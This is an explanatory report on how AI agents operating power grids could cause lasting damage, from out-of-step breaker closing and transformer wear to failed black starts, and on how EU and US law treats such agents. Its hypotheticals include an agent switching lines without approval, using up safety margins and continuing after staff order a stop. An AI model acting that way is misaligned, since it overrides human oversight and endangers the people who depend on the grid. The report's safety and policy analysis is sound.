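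If a breaker disconnects a generator from the grid, the generator loses its load, speeds up and drifts out of step with the grid. If the breaker then closes while the two are out of step, the grid abruptly forces the heavy rotor back into step, which can break the shaft.

In the Aurora test in March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory deliberately damaged a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by reprogramming a relay. The relay repeatedly opened a breaker and closed it again when the generator was out of step with the grid. The generator shook and smoked, and within about three minutes it was beyond repair.

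The danger grows very quickly. If both sides of the breaker have the same voltage *V* and are δ degrees out of step, the voltage across the open breaker is

2*V* × sin(δ/2)

If the grid runs at 60 hertz and the disconnected generator at 60.5, the generator gains half a cycle, or 180 degrees, on the grid every second.

| Time since the two were in step | Out of step by | Voltage across the breaker |
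|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 9° | 16% of normal |
| 0.33 seconds | 60° | 100% |
| 0.67 seconds | 120° | 173% |
| 1 second | 180° | 200% |

An agent told to reconnect a power station quickly could easily send the command at a bad moment. Normally, an interlock would keep the breaker open until the two sides of the circuit matched. The Aurora test worked because the researchers had changed the relay's program, so an agent that can edit relay settings is much more dangerous than one that can only operate breakers.

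Spinning too fast can also destroy a turbine. When a generator suddenly loses its load, steam keeps pushing the turbine. If the rotor stores enough energy to supply full output for four seconds, a typical figure, its speed at first rises by 12.5% a second. It would pass 110% of normal speed, where emergency trips usually act, in about 0.8 seconds, so only an automatic device at the turbine can respond in time.

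Vibration damages equipment more slowly. On 17 August 2009, turbine 2 broke loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia, and the flood that followed killed 75 people. A fire at another power station had disrupted communications the night before, so dispatchers assigned Sayano-Shushenskaya to balance the regional grid. The station's automatic controls used turbine 2 first. As the turbine's output rose and fell, it repeatedly passed through a range in which it vibrated heavily. The bolts holding down its cover already had fatigue cracks, and they gave way. The station did not have all ten turbines back until November 2014.

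This is probably the closest precedent for lasting damage in this scenario, although no AI agent was involved. A controller was doing the routine job of balancing supply and demand, but with a turbine that was unfit for it. The station's managers share much of the blame because they kept the turbine in service while it was vibrating badly. An agent choosing which turbine to use would need to know the condition of its bolts as well as how much power it could supply.

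Losing power can itself cause damage. An aluminium smelter keeps its cells of molten salt and metal at about 960°C by passing a current through them. After four or five hours without power, the contents start to solidify, and workers have to dig them out before restarting. The Portland smelter in Australia lost power for about five hours in December 2016 and needed months to recover.

A smelter is also an attractive customer to disconnect in an emergency, because one switch can free hundreds of megawatts and an hour without power does little harm. An agent told to cut off as few customers as possible could sensibly choose the smelter first and then leave it off too long.

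### Damage without an outage

An agent can also wear equipment out while keeping every customer supplied. Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between parts of the grid, contain paper insulation that ages faster as it gets hotter. For ordinary insulating paper, the international guide to loading transformers gives the rate as

2^((θ − 98)/6)

where θ is the temperature in °C at the hottest point of the winding. Every extra six degrees doubles the rate. If a transformer would last 40 years at 98°C, it would last about 10 at a constant 110°C.

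Engineers let transformers run hotter than normal for short periods because a few hours of faster insulation ageing is better than a blackout. But an agent told to get more power through existing equipment could run hundreds of transformers hot every day without setting off an alarm. For several years the company would see only savings. Then the transformers would start to fail at around the same time, and no single bad decision would explain the failures. A company can prevent this fairly easily by having the agent count insulation wear as an expense.

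### Replacing a large transformer

Large transformers are slow to replace because engineers design most of them for a particular site. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, puts the wait at two to four years, up from months as recently as 2020. One American factory quoted five years. In a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, cited by Power Magazine, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect power stations to the grid.

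*Material and Equipment Unavailability* gives a longer wait for large substation transformers, more than five years in 2024, up from one to two years before 2020. It is part of a 2026 risk assessment by MRO, the body that oversees grid reliability in the central United States and part of Canada. The estimates probably differ because they cover transformers of different sizes and from different manufacturers. A realistic range for a large unit is therefore two to five years.

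The shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect US supplies of transformers and other critical grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Many transformers in service are also decades old and near the end of their working lives. Yury Dvorkin, the study's lead author, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data centre developers who can pay extra for speed.

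Longer waits also mean that a company needs more spares. On average, the number of replacements on order is

failures per year × years of waiting

A company that loses four large transformers a year has about four on order if replacements take one year to arrive, and about 12 if they take three. Longer waits alone could make a stock of spares that was adequate in 2019 far too small now.

The Modern War Institute at West Point says there is no global stockpile of large transformers, and that a single one can weigh more than 200 tons. Utilities keep their own spares and share some of them. *Electricity Grid* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the Department of Energy wants more of the smaller utilities to take part. GAO's full audit, *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, covers two sharing programmes, STEP and RESTORE. The electricity industry designed STEP's binding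 duty to sell spares with terrorist attacks in mind, so it might not help a company whose own AI agent had burnt out its transformers, though RESTORE has a broader purpose.

An area can still have power during a five-year wait for a replacement transformer. The N-1 rule requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one transformer. After a larger loss, a company can bring in a mobile substation, move a transformer from a less important site or ration power in the affected area. The danger is losing several transformers that serve the same area, because these measures may then not be enough.

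### Restarting a dead grid

Even if nothing breaks, most power stations can't start by themselves. They need electricity for pumps, fans and controls. A black start usually goes like this:

1. A few stations, often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with diesel starters, start without outside power.
2. Operators clear a path through the dead grid and send power to a larger station, which then starts too.
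3. They reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance.
4. They repeat this in several places, then join the resulting islands once the islands are in step. Joining them at the wrong moment could cause the kind of damage seen in the Aurora test.

The third step often goes wrong. Suppose an island has 200 megawatts of generation running and can safely add 10 megawatts of load (5%) at a time. A neighbourhood that normally uses 6 megawatts may draw 12 as its heaters and fridges restart. If operators reconnect it all at once, the frequency drops, relays trip and the island may go dark again.

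Restoring power depends on telecommunications because people in many places have to act in the right order. Batteries power the relays and breakers at a substation for perhaps eight hours. After that, a crew has to bring a generator before anyone can close the breakers remotely. If the phones have failed too, the control room may not know which substations are ready.

Gas-fired power stations need pipelines, and some of the equipment that supplies the pipelines runs on electricity, so a power cut can reduce the fuel available to generate power. In Texas, the owners of gas facilities have to apply for protection from power cuts. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions* (Magness, 2021), the chief executive of ERCOT, the state's grid operator, told Congress that ERCOT doesn't choose which customers lose power and has no real-time information about gas supply. An agent with the same information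 could cut power to a compressor station without knowing that a power station depended on it.

Trained staff can make up for a lot of broken technology. When attackers disrupted part of Ukraine's grid in December 2015, crews drove to the substations, switched them by hand, and restored power within about six hours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that putting AI into more critical systems may reduce this kind of resilience. The paper is about attacks, but the point applies equally to accidents, because a company that has replaced its switching crews with agents has no one to send to the substations in either case.

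Spain restored its transmission grid within about 16 hours of the 2025 blackout, helped by power from France and Morocco, mild weather, and mostly undamaged equipment. A grid without those advantages could take much longer to restore.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas nearly found out whether such damage would last when power stations froze or ran short of fuel during a severe winter storm, while people turned up their heating. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the highest winter demand the grid had ever met, was out of service in ERCOT's area for more than two days.

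ERCOT ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but power stations kept failing and the frequency fell further. According to S&P Global (2021), it stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected. Many news reports said the grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. That figure, which came from Magness, is the time that was left before the nine-minute limit.

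Generators disconnect at low frequency because turbine blades can vibrate and crack when they turn at the wrong speed. But each disconnection worsens the shortage, which lowers the frequency further. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, according to Utility Dive, just above the 59.3 hertz at which automatic load shedding would have started. Magness told Congress it was unclear whether load shedding would have saved the grid under such strain.

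Operators stopped the fall by ordering more cuts. In all, ERCOT had utilities cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. The cuts left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for up to four days, according to the federal findings quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

Estimates differ on how long a full collapse would have lasted. At an ERCOT board meeting nine days later, Magness said the blackout could have lasted weeks or months, S&P Global reports. T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical* repeats that estimate and explains that ERCOT would have had to black-start its entire system. Magness gave a shorter range in the written answer to Congress in April, "several days to several weeks".

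The written answer is probably the better guide. At the February meeting, ERCOT was defending its handling of the crisis and had a reason to stress what its staff had prevented. But there was good reason to expect a slow restart, because Texas has only weak links to neighbouring grids and the cold that had stopped ordinary power stations also affected the ones meant for a black start. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the 13 main black-start generators had trouble at some point during the storm.

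The outages that did occur were deadly. The Texas Department of State Health Services attributed 246 deaths to the storm, 161 of them to exposure to the cold. Some of the others, such as 22 in traffic accidents, may have been unrelated to the outages. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people died in that period than would normally be expected.

### What $100 billion of damage would require

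*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. GovAI's scenario requires 100 million people to be affected for 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours, which is about 12,000 times as much.

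GovAI considers two ways attackers could make the damage last. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI finds no single technical obstacle to either. The main constraint is organisational, because the attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

These findings are about attackers, and only some apply to accidents.

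| GovAI's finding | Does it apply to an agent's accident? |
|---|---|
| $100 billion of damage needs about 100 million people without power for a week | Yes. The cost of lost power doesn't depend much on who caused it. |
| This is far beyond any past cyberattack | No. Past accidents have been much larger than past attacks. |
| Coordinating action against many targets is the main constraint | Partly. Copies of one agent can make the same mistake at many sites without coordinating. |
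| Fear of retaliation restrains powerful states | No. It doesn't prevent mistakes. |
| $10 billion of damage is much easier to cause | Probably. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. |

If the 50 million people affected by the 2003 blackout were without power for a day on average, they lost 1.2 billion person-hours of electricity, a fourteenth of what GovAI's $100 billion scenario requires. So an accidental blackout has come far closer to that scenario than any attack has.

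However, unlike a faulty agent, attackers can choose the equipment that is hardest to replace and strike again during the restart. Once staff suspect an agent, they can disconnect it and restart without it. An accidental outage would therefore last a week only if the agent had broken a lot of equipment, the restart kept failing for other reasons, or staff could not run the grid without their agents.

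The 2021 disaster in Texas shows why money is a difficult measure to use. It cost the state's economy an estimated $80 billion to $130 billion, according to S&P Global, although the outages involved only a few per cent as many person-hours as GovAI's scenario. The estimate includes damage from the cold itself, such as burst pipes. An outage during an emergency can therefore coincide with losses that only a far larger outage would cause on an ordinary day.

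### When an outage becomes a catastrophe

For the first few hours, most essential services can run on reserves. These figures are rough and vary a great deal between places.

| Reserve | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|
| Batteries at mobile phone masts | 2 to 8 hours |
| Water in towers and tanks | Half a day to 2 days |
| Diesel at telephone exchanges | 1 to 3 days |
| Diesel at hospitals | 2 to 4 days |

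Fuel trucks can extend the diesel supply, but depots need working pumps and drivers need to know where to go. So after about four days, several services may fail together, and each failure makes the others harder to fix. The length of a blackout therefore matters more than how many people lose power in the first minute.

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some people had no electricity for almost a year. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Maria as an analogy in estimating the cost of an AI disaster, because the hurricane also closed ports and disrupted health care and supply chains. It puts the damage at $90 billion, or 87% of the island's annual economic output. The government of Puerto Rico accepted an estimate of 2,975 deaths, or about 900 per million residents, compared with an official toll in Texas of about 55 per million people who lost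 power.

A blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 5,500 at the Texas rate and about 90,000 at Puerto Rico's. Neither figure is a forecast, because the weather caused some of the deaths directly and Puerto Rico's grid was already in poor condition. An agent also can't blow down thousands of poles as a storm can, so it would have to cause a similarly long outage another way.

An outage is most likely to become a catastrophe if it covers too large an area for neighbours to help and outlasts the reserves. It could last that long if transformers were destroyed and there were too few spares, or if attempts to restart the grid kept failing for lack of fuel, communications or staff. Extreme heat or cold would then raise the death toll sharply. An agent's mistake could plausibly cause the first blackout, but whether it became a catastrophe would depend mostly on decisions people had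 made years earlier, such as how many spare transformers to buy.

A short outage can still hurt people if it disables a safeguard at the wrong time. On 13 November 2026, an automatic system put too much chlorine into a hotel pool at Phantasialand, a theme park in Brühl, Germany. EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026) reports that emergency crews examined 15 guests and took four to hospital, according to the fire department. The operator told the broadcaster WDR that its monitoring equipment had emailed warnings, but staff did not receive them because of the Microsoft outage.

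*Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the injuries "a direct result of the outage", and the headline of Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Warnung per Mail* (2026) also blames the Outlook failure. Both overstate the outage's role, because the dosing system failed by itself and the outage only blocked the warning. The evidence that the outage blocked the warning is also the operator's own account. An audible alarm, which a security specialist suggested to WDR, could have alerted staff without email.

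Infrastructure companies can look for similar weaknesses before an emergency. In *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, Castellanos reports that in May 2026 CISA told electric utilities and other operators to plan for a crisis in which they lose access to telecommunications, the internet and their vendors, and can't count on outside help. The guidance is meant for international conflict, but a company that relies on agents could run a black-start exercise under the same conditions. Staff would restart a section of the grid on a simulator, with the agents switched off and the usual phones out of service, then go to real substations to check that the batteries, fuel and hand-operated switches work.

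## What the law requires when AI runs critical infrastructure

CISA can advise utilities to prepare for a crisis without their vendors, but utilities can ignore the advice. Most of what US officials have published about AI in infrastructure is also voluntary. The binding rules mostly cover either power grids in general or the companies that develop AI models. As of December 2026, none of the main US or EU rules requires a person's approval before an AI agent switches grid equipment.

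### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, counts six infrastructure uses: safety components in critical digital infrastructure (such as cloud services), in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This part of Annex III does not include warehouses or chemical plants.

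A lot therefore depends on what a safety component is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives two ways to qualify:

- The component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

A recital (an explanatory passage that guides courts but isn't binding by itself) narrows the first of these. Under it, a system meant only for automation, efficiency or better performance has no safety function.

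The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. Its *Critical Infrastructure* lists a system that adjusts traffic lights as an example of high-risk AI. A system that warns a grid control room of a coming outage is not high-risk, because operators decide what to do and a false warning does not itself cut power. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the whole category a "narrow gateway".

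Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns. In another example, the Commission describes almost the same software, with an operator checking the anomalies, but does not class it as high-risk. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to any harm is indirect, though it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability. Cascades often begin with this kind of indirect harm, so the test is poorly suited to them.

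The provider, usually the company that develops or sells the system, has most of the duties. It must identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. The system must also cope with errors and faults, including those that come from interacting with other systems. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The company that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*.

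None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same design, so if a vendor sells one unit of an agent in November 2027, a private grid company could install another in 2029 and still be exempt. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle this.

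The amendment exempted factory machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance and grid rules in the United States

The Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework in November 2024 that divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that operators monitor how their AI systems perform and be open about using them. NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of every kind. It helps a company organise its work on risk but doesn't set limits on specific actions, such as which breakers an agent may open.

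The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is much more specific about industrial equipment. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of such equipment when no person is in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and warn that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more tightly. They also advise companies to negotiate the right to switch off AI features that vendors build into their products, and to log an agent's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's. All of this is voluntary, as the document states.

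The 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners is also voluntary, and refers readers to CISA's document for industrial systems. The agent guidance recommends that humans approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and that the people who design or run the system, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own permissions. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with low-risk uses and widen an agent's autonomy later.

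The binding US rules for the high-voltage grid are NERC's reliability standards, which FERC approves and can enforce with fines of more than $1 million a day. Companies must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, act when it exceeds its limits, and staff their control rooms with certified operators. They must also authorise and document changes to important control software. NERC wrote these rules for people and conventional software. The rules do not mention AI, but they still apply when an AI operates the breakers, because the company remains responsible for its part of the grid. They generally do not cover the local networks that deliver power to homes, which state regulators oversee.

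Congress has added little. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from August, lists only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### How Montana dropped its shutdown requirement

Montana came close to requiring an off switch. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, covered critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. It would have imposed three duties on the company using the AI:

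1. Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.
2. Consider what a full shutdown might disrupt.
3. Test a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, and review it every year.

Legislators removed all three before passing the bill; MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports the removal of the first. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. (The other standard it names, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.) The company must develop the policy after deploying the system, and the act sets no deadline or penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

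The law is binding but may not cover many agents. It applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and it doesn't define "consequential decision". It also exempts networking technology and some systems that communicate in natural language to give users information or recommendations. This last exemption probably wouldn't cover an agent that opens circuit breakers, because the agent does more than inform or advise users, but a vendor could argue otherwise.

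The act's main purpose is to protect private computing from government restrictions, which partly explains the light treatment. Any restriction must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The original bill named the ability to shut down AI control as such an interest, but the final act names the risk policy instead. New Hampshire's 2026 right-to-compute bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

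### Laws for companies that develop frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A utility that only uses such a model has no duties under it. The larger developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

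- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An agent that blacks out a city by mistake while using its normal permissions does none of these. The 2021 Texas outages contributed to far more than 50 deaths, but an equally deadly accident caused by an agent would fall outside the definition if the agent had stayed under its user's control.

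SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury, even to one person. The law doesn't define loss of control, but a developer might have to report an incident if an agent kept switching lines after staff had ordered it to stop, and someone was hurt. The case for reporting would be much weaker if the agent made a bad decision within its permissions. The developer might never hear about the accident, because the law doesn't require the utility to tell the developer.

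New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to large developers, so neither regulates how a utility sets an agent's permissions.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, none of which is an electric utility. The accord and the state laws could reduce the danger indirectly if they lead developers to release models that take fewer reckless shortcuts.

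### An agent that switches lines without approval

Suppose a high-voltage grid operator buys an agent built on a frontier model. The operator tells the agent to keep every line within its limit at the lowest cost, and lets it open and close breakers by itself. One evening, acting within its permissions, the agent relieves a hot line the same way the agent in the four-line grid did. Another line fails 20 minutes later, and a city loses power for six hours.

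| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover this blackout? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for infrastructure | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Probably, unless the agent's design is older |
| NERC standards | Binding | Yes, but the company may have complied |
| Montana's infrastructure law | Binding | Perhaps, but it requires only a risk policy |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No |
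| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | They give the grid company no duties |
| CISA and Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | Yes, and the company went against it |
| Homeland Security and NIST frameworks | Voluntary | Only in general terms |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |

In the EU, the vendor could argue that its agent is not a safety component, because its purpose is to automate switching and save money. Recital 55 of the AI Act also supports the vendor, since it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure directly but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission compares one of its own examples to an emergency button, whereas an agent that runs the grid is part of how the grid functions. On this reading, an agent could become harder to classify as high-risk as the grid came to depend on it.

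The argument for including the agent is probably stronger. Keeping lines within their limits protects people and equipment, so the agent isn't only saving money. The amended definition also covers components whose malfunction endangers people. The traffic-light example also supports this reading, because that system acts by itself. But none of the Commission's electricity examples involves an agent that switches equipment, so a grid company can't be sure its agent is included.

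A vendor may also try to use its contract to keep its agent out of the high-risk class. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that under the draft guidelines, providers of general agent platforms should either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documents, marketing and contracts or accept the high-risk duties. If the grid company connected such an agent to its breakers despite the exclusion, the company would become the provider under the Act. It would have to document and test a system whose underlying model it had not built and might not be able to inspect.

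Even if everyone agreed that the agent was high-risk, the company could still let it switch lines without approval, because the Act requires that people can oversee and stop the system but not that they approve each action. The risk assessment should catch the agent's failure to check what would happen if each line were lost, since engineers have known about this danger for decades. It is less likely to catch a problem that appears only when several companies' agents react to one another, because each provider assesses its own system and no one has to test them together.

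The Act's rules on reporting accidents also have a gap. A provider must report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but this city had its power back after six hours. The provider would have to report the blackout if it caused death, serious injury or serious property damage, but otherwise it might not have to.

In the US, the grid company may not have broken any NERC rule. The agent's action left the grid unable to survive another failure, but the second line failed after 20 minutes, possibly before the next required assessment. The certified operators were in the control room, and the standards don't require them to approve every command. The company would have to report the outage to the Department of Energy if at least 50,000 customers lost power for an hour, whether or not AI was involved. Without the second failure, there would have been no outage to report,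 and other companies using the same agent might never have learned of its mistake.

Montana law requires a company to develop a risk policy only after it deploys an AI agent to run critical infrastructure, so the company could put the agent in charge of a power grid without one.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

Supporters of mandatory approval can cite advice from CISA and the Five Eyes, and argue that companies under pressure to cut costs will ignore it if it stays voluntary. An approval rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a named person approved each action.

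Opponents of requiring human approval can object that it would be slow. If an agent proposes 400 actions a day and each takes three minutes to review, operators spend 20 hours a day on reviews. If only the 5% of actions that reduce the grid's safety margin need approval, they spend one hour. No approval rule can cover the last seconds of a cascade, when people have no time to read a proposal. The law already lets relays act without human approval.

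A bigger weakness is that an approver may know no more than the agent. An operator who reviewed the move in the four-line grid would have seen every line within its limit and might well have approved it. E.ON's dispatchers chose a switching action themselves in 2006 and got it wrong because nobody had run the calculation. Approval therefore helps mainly when the approver has to check something the agent has not, such as by running a separate simulation of what happens if another line fails. People who approve hundreds of good proposals may also stop reading them carefully.

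The alternative is a performance-based rule, which sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The N-1 rule already works this way. Such a rule could let agents prevent blackouts that slower human control would allow, but large blackouts are so rare that a regulator could wait decades to see whether the rule works. The regulator would need to measure something that changes sooner, such as how much spare capacity the agent leaves on the lines.

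Waiting also leaves more customers without power if agents make blackouts rarer. In the earlier invented example, an average of 150,000 fewer customers a year lost power when the agent kept as much slack as people did, and 275,000 more lost power when it used up slack. On these numbers, delay is better unless the chance that the agent keeps the slack is above about 65%. A binding rule on slack could raise that chance a lot, and might make it safe to install agents sooner.

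The two sides could agree on some of this. The Five Eyes agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On a power grid, this could mean that an agent may support frequency immediately within preset limits, but needs approval to shut down reserves and can never change relay settings.

A mandatory fallback is easier to justify than mandatory approval of every action, because it doesn't slow the agent down and it helps even when the agent fails for a reason nobody predicted. The main cost is keeping trained staff and simpler controllers that the company rarely uses, so a company might not keep them voluntarily. The rule should allow conventional automation as well as manual control, since no person could take over some equipment fast enough. Montana's original bill came close by requiring a tested fallback plan, but "human control" would have been the wrong requirement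 for a fast-reacting chemical vessel.

Regulators may not be able to wait for an accident before they write such a rule. FERC took two years to order mandatory standards after data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2024. A company could install agents at hundreds of substations in less time.
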